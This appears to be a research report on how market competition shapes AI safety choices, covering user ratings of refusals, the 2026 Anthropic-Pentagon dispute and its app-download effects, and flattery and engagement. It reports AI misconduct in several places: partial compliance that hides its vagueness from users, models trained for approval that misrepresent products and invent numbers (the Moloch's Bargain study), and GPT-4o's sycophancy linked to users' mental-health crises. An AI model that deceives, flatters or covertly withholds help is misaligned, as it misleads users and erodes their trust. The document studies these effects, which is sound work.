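Each participant rated eight answers on seven-point scales. The style of the answer affected ratings a great deal, while the motive alone made almost no difference. People preferred full answers even when they were playing someone malicious. All four alternatives to a full answer lowered ratings, and flat refusal lowered them most. Partial compliance lowered positive ratings, such as helpfulness and satisfaction, less than half as much as flat refusal did.

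Participants playing a malicious role reacted worse to refusals than those playing an innocent one, which seems to contradict the more forgiving votes on flagged prompts in Chatbot Arena. Role-playing may explain some of the discrepancy. Zheng and colleagues couldn't verify that people stayed in character, and someone pretending to want offensive jokes isn't much like someone who really wants them.

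Users may prefer partial compliance because they don't realize that the assistant has refused. As the researchers define it, such an answer appears cooperative but is deliberately vague, and it never states that the assistant is holding anything back. If so, this safety measure succeeds commercially because it is hard to notice, which makes the assistant somewhat less honest. An assistant could instead give the same general information and say that it has left out the details, but the experiment didn't include that version.

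Users also respond better to longer refusals. Pasch found that in Chatbot Arena, an ethical refusal that was one standard deviation longer won about 9 percentage points more often. Kireyev found that short refusals by the November 2023 version of GPT-4 lowered the chance that the user would send another message by 16.6 percentage points, while long ones lowered it by 9.6. Neither study assigned length at random, so part of the difference could arise because models write longer refusals when a request is mild.

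How much users' views of refusals affect a provider's next model depends on whose judgments the provider trains on. *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (Pasch, 2025) found that language models acting as judges rate ethical refusals significantly more favorably than human users do. Zheng and colleagues tested six models that score answers, most of them built for use in training. The models often ranked partial compliance last, and several ranked flat refusals first when the user's motive was malicious. Providers that rely on AI judges will therefore tend to keep refusals that users dislike, and retraining on users' votes will tend to remove them.

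### Admitting that it doesn't know

Assistants also refuse when they lack a reliable answer, which protects the user. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether users welcome this kind of refusal. In the study, 599 Americans each read an AI system's responses to 18 questions on subjects such as health, law and finance. Some responses were correct and others were made up. The system declined to answer none, two or four of the questions, depending on the participant's group.

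Participants rated their satisfaction from 1 (not at all satisfied) to 5 (completely satisfied). They liked correct answers best, then made-up ones, and refusals least, even though they recognized that the made-up answers were less accurate. The reported differences imply average ratings of roughly 3.8, 3.0 and 1.4, respectively.

Giving a reason, such as conflicting information, raised satisfaction with refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 when the system refused only two questions. When it refused four, the increase from 1.24 to 1.41 was not statistically significant. Even a rare refusal with an explanation scored about 1.1 points below a made-up answer. Replacing a made-up answer with a correct one would raise satisfaction by about 0.75 points. A provider that trained a model on such ratings would therefore reward correct answers, but it would also penalize refusing a question instead of making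 up an answer.

The refusals didn't increase people's confidence in the remaining answers, either. But participants in this experiment had no reason to be more confident, because half of the system's answers were wrong whether or not it refused some questions. If a real system declined mainly when it would have been wrong, a smaller share of its answers would be wrong, and a regular user might eventually notice.

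Participants' overall opinion of the system, including whether they intended to use it again, did not differ significantly among the groups. A few refusals may therefore not drive many users away, even if users dislike them. The participants also had nothing at stake, since they neither chose the questions nor acted on the answers.

### What refusals do to market shares

If users dislike refusals, a model that refuses less can attract some of them even if it is worse in other ways. *User preferences for large language model refusals* (Kireyev and Vitorino, 2025) estimated this effect from votes on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena). Proprietary models gave better answers and had larger market shares but refused more often, which allowed weaker open-source models to compete for risky prompts. Requiring all models to follow the same moderation policy could therefore increase market concentration,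 which agrees with the entry model.

The effect on a whole market may still be small. Suppose a leading model wins 60 percent of ordinary prompts but only 20 percent of risky ones, and 5 percent of prompts are risky. Its overall share is then 58 percent, 2 points lower than if it won 60 percent of both. Arena voters also choose again for every prompt, whereas a subscriber can keep a strict assistant for work and use a free open model for the occasional request the assistant refuses.

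### The Pentagon dispute

Anthropic's refusal in its conflict with the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, was much more public. According to ChatAI's *Claude App Downloads Jump as Anthropic’s Pentagon Clash Draws Attention*, chief executive Dario Amodei reportedly declined to let the government use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) reports that Anthropic lost its Pentagon contract on February 27, 2026, shortly after President Trump called it a "Radical Left AI company." The Defense Department also labeled the company a supply-chain risk.

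OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal the same day. Fortune (2026) reported that the deal was worth nine figures and that users were spreading the message "Cancel ChatGPT" on Reddit and X. A boycott campaign called QuitGPT urged people to leave the service. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Claude was the most popular iPhone app in the United States by Saturday and the most downloaded app on all phones on Monday. Appfigures, an app data company, estimated Monday's US downloads at about 149,000 for Claude and 124,000 for ChatGPT.

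OpenAI soon partly changed course. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company shouldn't have rushed the announcement and would amend the contract to rule out domestic surveillance of US citizens, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract*. This partly supports the idea of a race to the top, since a competitor moved toward one of Anthropic's conditions. But customers were only one source of pressure on OpenAI, and the amendment Altman described doesn't mention autonomous weapons.

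### How many users moved

The most widely quoted figure, a 295 percent jump in ChatGPT uninstalls, comes from the market intelligence firm Sensor Tower. Its analyst Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, published it with several others. Most are changes from one day to the next, which look less dramatic in context:

| Reported change in the United States | Context |
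|---|---|
| ChatGPT uninstalls rose 295% on February 28 | Lee gives no absolute number |
| ChatGPT downloads fell 13% on February 28 and 5% on March 1 | They had risen 14% on February 27, so the total decline over three days was about 6% |
| ChatGPT's daily users fell 13% on February 28 | They were down only 2% from the previous week |
| One-star reviews of ChatGPT rose 775% on February 28 | Later figures imply an increase from about 50 reviews to about 430 |
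| Claude downloads rose 37% on February 27 and 51% on February 28 | Together, these increases roughly doubled its daily downloads |

Even a large jump in uninstalls can involve a small share of users. If one ChatGPT user in 1,000 normally deletes the app each day, an increase of 295 percent means that about four in 1,000 do. Uninstalls averaged three times their usual level over the first four days, so on the same assumption an additional 0.8 percent of users deleted the app in that period.

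Claude gained more in relative terms. Its daily US users rose by about 27 percent in three days, and its in-app subscription revenue rose by about 60 percent in two. The revenue is the best evidence that some newcomers were willing to pay. But ChatGPT's mobile audience was 60 times as large, so a small fraction of its users switching could have produced a surge for Claude.

Lee's figures end on March 3, when uninstalls were still rising and Claude had been at the top of the App Store for four days, so the shift lasted at least that long. They can't show whether the new users stayed or whether people who had deleted ChatGPT came back. On the Monday after the deal, ChatGPT's daily users worldwide were already up 3 percent from the day before.

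### Other reasons for Claude's rise

Claude was already becoming more popular before the dispute. It ranked 124th in the App Store on January 28 and 42nd on February 8, the day Anthropic ran Super Bowl advertisements mocking OpenAI's decision to put ads in ChatGPT. According to 9to5Mac, it first entered the top ten on February 13, two weeks before Anthropic lost the contract.

An Anthropic spokesperson said that Claude then stayed in the top ten nearly every day, according to EMARKETER's *Claude surges past ChatGPT on iOS*. But Lee writes that Claude climbed more than 20 places after February 22, which would put it outside the top 20 on that date. The two may have used different charts. The discrepancy affects estimates of how much of the rise came after the dispute began.

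About half of Claude's growth in daily users between the start of February and March 2 may have come before the dispute. ChatAI cites estimates by the web analytics firm Similarweb that Claude had about 5 million daily users at the beginning of February and 11.3 million on March 2. If its worldwide use grew as fast as its American use in the days after the dispute, Claude would have had about 8 million daily users just before it. This estimate is approximate because it combines data from two firms.

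The effect of politics is harder to separate from that of safety. Trump's attack gave his opponents a reason to download Claude whatever they thought about AI, and may have given his supporters a reason not to. The dispute also generated a lot of free publicity. Downloads of Google's Gemini, which had no part in the dispute, rose 9 percent over the same weekend, compared with a daily average of 2 percent before. Some people may have been looking for any alternative to ChatGPT, and others may have become more interested in AI.

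Anthropic had also recently made switching easier by letting users import another assistant's saved memories into Claude. With so many overlapping causes, the figures can't show how many users came because Anthropic had taken a stand. Surveying new subscribers about why they joined, and checking six months later whether they were still paying, would be more informative.

Even so, the stand was more credible than an ordinary safety promise because it was expensive. Any company can claim to care about misuse, but one that didn't care would be unlikely to give up a large contract over it. The dispute therefore gave customers evidence about Anthropic that they could not have got from using Claude. But that evidence was mainly about surveillance and weapons, so customers could learn little from it about whether Claude gives frank advice.

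### Business buyers

The Pentagon, also a customer, could see exactly which uses Anthropic ruled out, and it took its business elsewhere. About 417,000 subscribers paying $20 a month would bring in $100 million a year, the smallest nine-figure sum. The supply-chain label threatened further losses. Jennifer Huddleston of the libertarian Cato Institute called the government's responses "potentially crippling," according to The Philadelphia Inquirer.

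Most businesses have different reasons to care about safety. A company that acts on a wrong answer may pay for it, so it should value an assistant that admits ignorance more than Nahar and colleagues' participants did. Let *g* be the gain from a correct answer and *c* the cost of a wrong one. If a refusal costs nothing, an answer is better than a refusal only when the probability that it is correct exceeds

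*c* / (*c* + *g*).

Suppose a correct answer saves a law office $50 and a wrong one costs it $2,000. The assistant should then answer only if it is at least 97.6 percent sure. For a customer who would save the same $50 but lose only $10 from a mistake, 16.7 percent is enough. An assistant with one fixed threshold can therefore be too cautious for some customers and too reckless for others, so a provider could gain by letting business customers set their own.

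Businesses ought to want this, but they may not buy it. The employees who use an assistant daily may dislike its refusals as much as anyone, while a different department deals with the consequences of mistakes. Independent evidence on purchases is scarce. Anthropic has concentrated on businesses and developers for years and has published research that helped give it a reputation for responsibility, as 9to5Mac notes. Its success with these customers could come from that reputation, but also from how well Claude writes code.

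Businesses that build chat products on another company's model have weaker reasons to want refusals. Kireyev points out that they can't adjust how often the model refuses, but they can measure how much its refusals hurt their business, and the measurement costs about $0.30 per 1,000 conversations. They have no comparable figure for the harm that refusals prevent. A companion app that compares models this way will see a reason to choose the more permissive one.

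Such businesses risk losing users after a single failure. Kireyev cites a study of a bank's chatbot in which about 45 percent of long-term departures followed one exchange that failed to help the customer. That figure leaves out customers who had the same experience and stayed, so it can't be used to predict how many a refusal would drive away.

### What people would pay for safety

Researchers usually put a price on a feature with a choice experiment, in which people choose repeatedly between products that differ in several respects, including price. If half of them preferred a $23-a-month assistant with an independent safety audit to an otherwise identical $20 one without it, the audit would be worth $3 a month to the typical customer. Kireyev and Vitorino come closest, because they use a model to weigh refusals against the quality of answers. But arena voters pay nothing, and a refusal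 is only one sign of a safer model. None of these studies asked people to give up money or performance for protection against a catastrophe.

Without better evidence, the best guide to how users will respond to a safety measure is whom it burdens. Buyers reward reliability when it means more correct answers, which have no downside for them, but they dislike being told that the assistant doesn't know, unless a mistake would have serious consequences for them. They penalize refusals of their own requests, though a little less when the request is plainly harmful or the assistant offers some help. The people who downloaded Claude in February 2026 may well have been rewarding a refusal, but Anthropic had refused a request from the Pentagon, not from them.

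## What happens to a provider that declines to cultivate user influence

Users can see a refusal, and the news told them about Anthropic's lost contract. If a provider leaves flattery or emotional pleas out of its assistant, they see nothing. The provider gives up whatever ratings and return visits those features would have brought, and few customers know that it did. The argument that competition penalizes such a provider, an abstainer, has four premises:

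1. Cultivating influence raises ratings or return visits.
2. Users don't detect it, or don't punish it when they do.
3. Ratings and return visits bring revenue and training data.
4. Rivals don't abstain.

If all four premises hold, the abstaining provider earns less and learns less than its rivals every month, and the gap can widen. But each premise is open to a serious objection.

### Whether influence raises ratings

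Most experiments on sycophancy support the first premise, at least when the alternative is a critical or strictly neutral assistant. The best evidence against it is that Conlon and Schwardmann's participants, on average, didn't prefer an extra-flattering chatbot to an ordinary one. This suggests that a provider whose chatbot flatters the ordinary amount wouldn't lose users to a more flattering competitor, but a provider that declines to cultivate user influence may have to flatter less than that.

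Flattery may also influence people less than experts assume. Conlon and Schwardmann found that an ordinary chatbot, though sycophantic, moved participants' decisions away from their initial leanings. They had asked 249 researchers to predict the effect of a sycophantic chatbot, and 82.3 percent expected it to push people further toward those leanings.

However, a provider that trains its model on whatever people prefer can end up rewarding flattery without having decided in advance that flattery is the best way to compete.

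### Training a model to win an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, first circulated in October 2025, El and Zou tested what models learn when they train only to win approval. They used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on three writing tasks:

- a sales pitch for an electronics product, from its Amazon description;
- a campaign speech for a congressional candidate, from a biography;
- a social media post about a news article.

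The instructions told the models to stay faithful to the source material. Training then worked like this:

1. The model writes two messages about the same product, candidate or article, and reasons before each one.
2. Twenty simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, comment on the two messages and choose one.
3. The model trains on the message that the majority chose, together with the reasoning behind it.

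This method is called rejection fine-tuning. A second method, text feedback, also trains the model to predict the audience's comments so it can learn why a message won. The simulated people came from a set of character biographies. One example is recognizably Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*, and another is a washed-up actor from *Galaxy Quest*.

El and Zou then had each trained model compete against its untrained version on 1,024 new items per task. A win rate of 50 percent would mean that training had made no difference. Another model, GPT-4o, checked every message for harmful behavior. With text feedback, the results were:

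| Behavior | Qwen's win rate | Qwen's messages flagged, before → after | Llama's win rate | Llama's messages flagged, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 50.5% | 0.91% → 1.27% | 55.9% | 2.28% → 2.60% |
| Populist language in speeches | 53.0% | 26.69% → 29.87% | 54.9% | 23.02% → 24.97% |
| Unsupported numbers in speeches | 53.0% | 5.70% → 7.23% | 54.9% | 5.08% → 6.41% |
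| Encouragement of unsafe acts in posts | 57.5% | 1.60% → 1.86% | 52.4% | 0.98% → 1.37% |
| Unsupported numbers in posts | 57.5% | 1.66% → 4.79% | 52.4% | 7.78% → 5.53% |

Harmful behavior became more common in nine of the ten cases. Rejection fine-tuning also increased it in nine of ten, with somewhat smaller gains in approval on average.

The abstract's figures sound more dramatic because they are relative increases. "188.6% more disinformation" on social media means the share of Qwen's posts with an unsupported number rose from 1.66 to 4.79 percent. Two of the abstract's three comparisons also combine results from different training runs. The abstract pairs a 6.3 percent gain in sales with a 14.0 percent rise in deceptive marketing, but the model with that gain became only 5.7 percent more deceptive. The election comparison pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increases in disinformation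 and populism.

The categories are broad. Disinformation here means any number not in the source. In one example, a post reported 80 deaths from a bombing when the article said at least 78. Populist language may be divisive, but it isn't necessarily deceptive. A clearer case of deception was a sales pitch that praised a watch case's soft silicone, a material the product description never mentioned.

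Deception probably accounts for little of the approval gained in sales. Only 2.6 percent of the trained Llama's pitches were misleading. Even if all of those won, and honest versions would have won half the time, the deception explains at most 1.3 points of a 5.9-point gain. For Qwen's social media posts, unsupported numbers explain at most 2.4 points of a 7.5-point gain. A company that removed the flagged messages would therefore have kept most of its advantage, if the judge caught nearly all the misleading ones. The judge agreed with human reviewers on 88 of 100 examples. El and Zou suggest suppressing such behavior during training, though they warn that no set of checks can catch every kind. The effect of populist language is harder to bound this way because it appeared in about a quarter of the speeches, and flattery in an assistant could be just as common.

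The results also depend on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described only by age, sex, education, income and place of residence. Training raised approval about as much as before, or more. Misrepresentation and populism increased again in every combination of model and training method, but the other three behaviors fell in seven of twelve combinations.

A small test with real people supports the gains in approval. After attention checks, 38 participants compared pairs of product descriptions and preferred the trained Llama's version in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2 percent, which is very close to the simulated result. The test doesn't show that people preferred the misleading descriptions, and no participant received the product. A buyer who finds that the case isn't silicone may return it and avoid the seller. Even in the simulations, each choice was separate,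 so no audience could punish a model for an earlier lie.

The experiment also differs from the market for assistants. Its two models persuaded an audience on behalf of a seller, whereas an assistant collects ratings from the person it advises. Commercial assistants are also much larger than those models. The mechanism still carries over to assistants, since training for approval can increase deception that nobody asked for, even when the instructions forbid it.

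### Whether users notice and leave

Some users do notice the flattery, contrary to the second premise. Many of the Reddit users whom Noshin and colleagues studied believed that OpenAI had made ChatGPT agreeable on purpose, to keep people engaged and attract subscribers. Some tried to remove the flattery by customizing ChatGPT, felt that this made it less intelligent, and stopped using AI for emotional matters altogether. The flattering provider loses some visits as a result, but a provider that doesn't flatter gains nothing if those users never try its product.

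People don't always like flattery less when they notice it. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025), a paper on sycophancy in conversation, cites studies in which flattery from a computer raised people's evaluations even when they recognized it as insincere or inaccurate.

Conlon and Schwardmann found that people who used AI at least weekly were no more vulnerable to being pushed toward their initial leanings, so experience may offer some protection. But the more sycophantic chatbot made participants more certain of their decisions than the ordinary one did. It also apparently reduced their errors by less on tasks with a correct answer, though this difference was not always statistically significant. Someone who judges an assistant by how sure he feels afterward could easily choose the worse one.

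A hypothetical market shows how much detection matters. An abstainer competes with one influencing firm. Each month, a share *s* of the abstainer's users moves to the influencing firm because its assistant is more pleasant, and a share *d* of the influencing firm's users notices some harm and moves the other way. If *x* is the influencing firm's market share, the market settles when the two flows are equal:

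*s*(1 − *x*) = *dx*, so *x* = *s*/(*s* + *d*).

Starting from an even split, the influencing firm's share develops as follows:

| Users the abstainer loses each month, *s* | Users the influencing firm loses each month, *d* | Influencing firm's share after a year | Where it settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 4% | 50% | 50% |
| 4% | 1% | 64% | 80% |
| 2% | 1% | 55% | 67% |
| 1% | 4% | 36% | 20% |

In the second row, influence also makes users less likely to realize that something is wrong. The influencing firm is no more attractive than in the first row, but it ends up with four fifths of the market, while the abstainer keeps one fifth.

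The outcome also depends on where disappointed users go. Suppose that *s* and *d* are both 4 percent, but half of those who leave the influencing firm stop using assistants altogether, as some of the Reddit users did. If no new customers join, the market shrinks by about 1.2 percent a month, and the influencing firm holds 59 percent of what remains. Nobody has measured either rate for real assistants.

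### Competition for attention

The third premise connects visits to money, and the connection is direct for a service that sells advertising. *Addictive Platforms* (Ichihashi and Kim, 2022) models competition between such services, in which each platform chooses how addictive to be. A more addictive service gives the user less benefit overall, but an extra minute on it is worth more to her, so she spends more time there once she has joined. Infinite scrolling is a typical feature that has this effect.

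Personalization can work the same way. Users give up some privacy by handing over personal data, and each minute they then spend on the service is more rewarding. This may be true of an assistant that remembers its users.

The user in the model knows how addictive each service is. She decides which ones to join and then divides her time among them. Suppose she has one hour a day, and that *a* hours on a service with addictiveness *d* are worth 100(1 − *e*<sup>−(*a* − *d*)</sup>) points to her. This is one of the formulas that Ichihashi and Kim suggest. With no other cost to her time, it gives these results:

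| Market | Addictiveness | How she divides the hour | Her total benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One free platform | 0 | All on one | 63 |
| Two free platforms | 0.17 each | Half each | 56 |
| Two free platforms, one of which abstains | 0 and 0.24 | 38% on the abstainer, 62% on its rival | 63 |
| Two platforms that charge a flat price | 0 each | Half each | 79, or 48 after paying |

A single platform gets all the time a user has for platforms anyway, so it has no reason to be addictive. Two competing platforms each become more addictive to take time from the other, until the user is about to drop one of them. The user ends up worse off than with a monopoly, despite having more services to choose from.

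When a user has plenty of time, by contrast, competition makes services less addictive. A monopolist gains by keeping her on its service longer, so it makes the service as addictive as it can without putting her off joining. If there is a rival, she can refuse a service that addictive and use the other one, so neither provider can make its service as addictive as a monopolist would.

This model weakens the objection that users will punish addictiveness they notice. The user knows exactly how addictive each service is and prefers to join less addictive ones, yet she still spends more time on the more addictive one. The provider that abstains in the table keeps her as a customer but gets 24 percent less of her time than it would in an equal contest. If it sells advertising, its revenue falls accordingly.

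The premise fails when revenue doesn't depend on how much time users spend. In the last row, each platform charges a flat price, and both choose zero addictiveness because any more would only lower what the user is willing to pay. Ichihashi and Kim find that the user can be worse off under flat pricing, as she is here, because the platforms charge her for much of the improvement. Banning free, attention-funded assistants therefore might not help users, even if it made the products better.

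*Algorithmic Content Selection and the Impact of User Disengagement* (Calvano, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2024) models an app whose users may stop opening it after bad experiences. A current user continues with probability *f*, which rises with satisfaction, and one who has left returns with the lower probability (1 − *c*)*f*, where *c* is friction. An addictive rival increases friction for a less addictive app because people who try the rival are less likely to return to the less addictive one.

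Friction lowers revenue, but it can also make satisfaction more valuable. Suppose better service raises *f* from 0.90 to 0.95. With a friction of 0.5, the share of days on which a person uses the app rises from 82 to 90 percent. With a friction of 0.9, it rises from 47 to 66 percent. An abstainer with addictive rivals has fewer visits but more to gain from pleasing its users. However, satisfaction in this model means whatever makes people continue. Better answers raise it, and flattery might do so at lower cost to the provider.

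### Competition for data

Visits also bring training data. *Competing AI* (Ginart, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) studies competition for this data among several prediction models, each of which starts with a small random dataset. Each new user picks one model, with some preference for those that predict correctly for her, and only that model adds her data to its training set.

In one simulation, four neural networks competed to recognize five hand postures. When users were good at picking the right network, each network soon specialized in one or two postures and did badly on the rest. Specialization made the models less accurate for the population as a whole, but users could still benefit because they tended to choose the specialist that suited them. Service was often best with a moderate number of competitors, because with too many, each had too little data.

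Fewer users do not necessarily mean a worse product for a provider that declines to cultivate user influence. Its remaining users presumably like frank answers, and their data make the assistant better for people like them. But the provider learns little from those data about the people who left, so winning them back gets harder.

Dean, Curmei and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining*, are more optimistic. In their model, groups of users gradually shift toward whichever service works better for them, while each service keeps retraining on its current users. They prove that in every outcome that survives small disturbances, each group uses a single service. Under mild assumptions, the division that is best for users overall is one of these outcomes.

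Suppose that 70 percent of people like an assistant best when 75 percent of its arguments support them, and the other 30 percent prefer an even balance. A single provider that minimizes the average squared distance from these preferences would choose 67.5 percent, which matches neither group's preference. With two providers, each could match one group exactly. The one offering an even balance would hold 30 percent of the market, so competition would sustain restraint as a niche product.

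That result assumes that people move toward what is better for them. If they judge by how pleasant a conversation was, the same process sorts them by their taste for flattery, and the people flattery harms most may end up with the provider that flatters most. The model also doesn't guarantee that a market will reach the best of its stable outcomes.

A provider may not get the chance to find out whether frankness would succeed. *Competing Bandits* (Aridor, Mansour and colleagues, 2020) models two firms that learn by trying different options on their users. A greedy firm always gives the next user whatever looks best so far, while a firm that explores sometimes tries something else, which makes its service slightly worse now but usually better later.

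When every user picks the firm that currently looks better, in theory both firms should be greedy rather than explore. A firm that explores falls behind early, gets fewer users and therefore less data, and falls further behind. Aridor and colleagues call the extreme case a "death spiral" and find strong evidence of it in simulations. Adding some users who choose at random reverses the result. The exploring firm then keeps learning, and if its learning method is sufficiently better, it eventually attracts all the users who compare firms.

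Greedy learning, which favors whatever has performed best so far, can overlook frankness. In Kirk and colleagues' study, the extra appeal of a friendly assistant faded within weeks, so a provider that tried a plainer one for a few days would see mainly the initial loss of appeal. Under intense competition, it might not have enough users left by the time the results improved. Even a provider that tests frankness thoroughly may not decline to cultivate influence, because it could find that flattery is profitable.

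### Whether rivals abstain too

The fourth premise is that some other provider will always flatter users more. So far, judging by Conlon and Schwardmann's comparison of existing models, providers mostly haven't made their models as sycophantic as they could. But they may be holding back only because they see no profit in it, in which case their restraint would end as soon as one of them saw a profit.

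A provider's restraint doesn't bind businesses that retrain its model. All the experiments in *Moloch's Bargain* took about 75 hours of computing on a single chip, and one training run took an hour or two. At $2 an hour, a company could train a small open model to win more approval for less than $5, plus the cost of the simulated audience. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, OpenAI's safeguards rejected the election task but allowed the sales and social media tasks.

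Rival providers might prefer that none of them cultivate user influence. In the example with two free platforms, each gets half of the user's time whether both are addictive or neither is, so any money they spend on becoming addictive is wasted. Ichihashi and Kim show that when these costs are high enough, every platform earns more under a shared limit on addictiveness. Each could still gain by breaking the limit alone, so the agreement needs enforcement. Users are unlikely to enforce it by limiting their own time, because no single user's choice affects how the platforms design their services.

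New firms make such restraint harder to sustain. If flattery counts as performance, an established provider that declines to flatter is like the incumbent with a strict safety constraint in Jagadeesan and colleagues' entry model. A less constrained entrant can match its appeal with less data by flattering more. Simulations by Aridor and colleagues give another reason to expect newcomers to flatter more. A firm that entered late often did best by greedily choosing whatever looked best at the time, while the first firm had more reason to explore.

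### When abstaining wins

A provider that declines to cultivate user influence does well when people use only one assistant and can compare products before they choose. Ichihashi and Kim note that if the user in their model could join at most one platform, she would choose one with zero addictiveness. A platform can't profit from taking her time away from a rival she doesn't use. People may settle on one assistant if it stores years of their conversations, but the provider then benefits only if their first choice is well informed, because switching later is difficult.

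Customers who verify results also help the provider that abstains. A lender can give two assistants 500 old loan applications and count how often each one's advice would have lost money. If flattery makes employees more confident but less accurate, this test will reveal the problem, which a satisfaction survey would miss. Verification increases *d* in the switching example and may reduce *s*, since a company that tests before it buys is less likely to move to the flattering firm. Verification works much less well for advice about a marriage or a friendship, because nobody has a list of correct answers.

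A flat subscription gives a provider no reward for keeping people online, but it can still reward the provider for making them attached. Suppose a subscriber pays $20 a month and each hour of use costs the provider 20 cents. A user who spends 10 hours a month with the assistant earns the provider $18 a month, and one who spends 40 hours earns it only $12. If both renewed equally often, the provider would want shorter conversations. But suppose the heavy user is attached to the assistant and renews 95 percent of the time, while the light user renews 90 percent of the time. The heavy user then stays for 20 months on average and is worth $240, while the light user stays for 10 months and is worth $180. Subscriptions best protect a provider that declines to cultivate user influence when renewal depends on results, as when a company's purchasing department makes the decision and gives little weight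 to employees' fondness for the assistant.

A provider that declines to cultivate user influence needs enough secure customers to survive until the benefits of restraint appear. In Aridor and colleagues' model, even a small group of users who don't compare firms can make patient learning worthwhile. A provider with long business contracts has such a group, but a startup whose users can all leave next month lacks one, even if its assistant would serve them better within a year.

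## How OpenAI, Anthropic and other providers have handled sycophancy and engagement

OpenAI tests new versions of ChatGPT on some of its users before releasing them to everyone, so it can directly observe customers who could cancel a subscription, which academic experiments on flattery haven't done. In April 2025, it released a version that had done well in one of these tests, then withdrew it within days because it was too flattering.

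### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's second account of the episode, explains how it normally trains and tests an update. During training, several reward signals score the model's answers on qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. OpenAI then runs automated tests, has expert employees try the model, and gives it to a small number of users in an A/B test, which tracks their ratings and how much they use it.

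The April update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model at the time, added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other changes. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A small increase in the weight given to user ratings can make training favor flattery. Suppose a frank answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. If ratings count for 20 percent of the total, the frank answer scores higher, 7.4 to 6.6. If they count for 40 percent, the flattering answer does, 7.2 to 6.8.

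*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It reports that OpenAI A/B tested several candidate versions of ChatGPT. Users preferred the answers from one version, which employees called HH, and were more likely to come back to it every day.

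This is the best real-world evidence that cultivating influence can raise both ratings and return visits. It isn't conclusive, because the engineers were also trying to improve the model's science, coding and memory, and some users may have come back for those. OpenAI hasn't published the size of the effect.

The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought that HH, a new version, was too quick to validate users and prolong conversations. But OpenAI did not require new versions to pass a sycophancy test, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI's managers gave more weight to favorable numbers than to the impressions of a few experts.

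OpenAI completed the release on Friday, April 25. Users immediately complained about the flattery, and one got ChatGPT to say that a "soggy cereal cafe" had potential as a business. On Sunday night, the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version.

The complaints are evidence against the premise that users don't notice when a provider cultivates influence, but what they noticed was an extreme case. The late-March version that OpenAI restored was also sycophantic by the company's own account, since chief executive Sam Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too flattering. OpenAI kept the March version because it was better at math, science and coding than earlier ones. The complaints led OpenAI to remove the most conspicuous flattery, but hundreds of millions of people kept using a model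 with a milder form of it.

It's also unclear why people in the A/B test liked a version that the public mocked. The test averaged the reactions of many users who would never post a complaint, while the protest came from the most vocal ones. Flattery may also become tiresome after the first few conversations. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

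OpenAI's reversal came too quickly for many subscriptions to have lapsed, so embarrassment and concern about harm explain it better than lost customers. The company also promised to block future releases over problems with a model's behavior, even if A/B tests looked good.

### GPT-5 and the return of GPT-4o

OpenAI had other reasons to reduce flattery. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. By November 2025, the company faced five wrongful death lawsuits.

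GPT-5, released on August 7, 2025, was less flattering than GPT-4o. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* claims significant progress in minimizing sycophancy, and outside research supports the claim. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) cites a study by Kirgis and colleagues that used simulated users in 20-turn conversations, many on high-risk subjects. On a scale with a maximum of 3, overt flattery in the ChatGPT app averaged 1.66 for GPT-4o and 0.78 for GPT-5.

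Many users hated the change. OpenAI had removed the older models from ChatGPT without warning, and one Reddit post calling this a bait-and-switch got 10,000 upvotes, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*. The poster wrote that GPT-4o had helped with anxiety and depression. Within three days of the release, Altman had promised to bring GPT-4o back.

OpenAI restored GPT-4o for Plus subscribers. Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism* reports that Altman admitted the company had underestimated how much people valued some of GPT-4o's qualities, "even if GPT-5 performs better in most ways." OpenAI then made GPT-5 warmer. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates GPT-5 tone to sound warmer after user feedback*, the model would use phrases such as "good question" more often, though OpenAI said its internal tests showed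 no increase in flattery.

OpenAI made GPT-5 less sycophantic than GPT-4o, and customers demanded GPT-4o back. The backlash is consistent with the penalty for restraint that the theory predicts, but the two models also differed in other ways. Platformer, whose author discloses that his boyfriend works at Anthropic, notes that some people were angry about broken workflows. Others suspected that ChatGPT was sending their questions to cheaper models. OpenAI could have avoided much of the backlash by keeping the old models available for a few months.

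Surge AI, a company that sells human evaluations of AI, had evaluators compare answers from GPT-4o and GPT-5 side by side. The evaluators slightly preferred GPT-4o, even though they had no workflows to lose. Surge AI describes GPT-4o as a "sycophantic friend" and GPT-5 as a "polite professional." A slight average preference doesn't explain the intensity of the protest, which probably came from a minority strongly attached to GPT-4o.

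People also become attached to models from companies that don't pursue engagement in the same way. Five days before GPT-5 came out, about 200 people in San Francisco held a mock funeral for Claude 3 models that Anthropic had shut off. Attachment alone is therefore weak evidence that a provider encouraged it.

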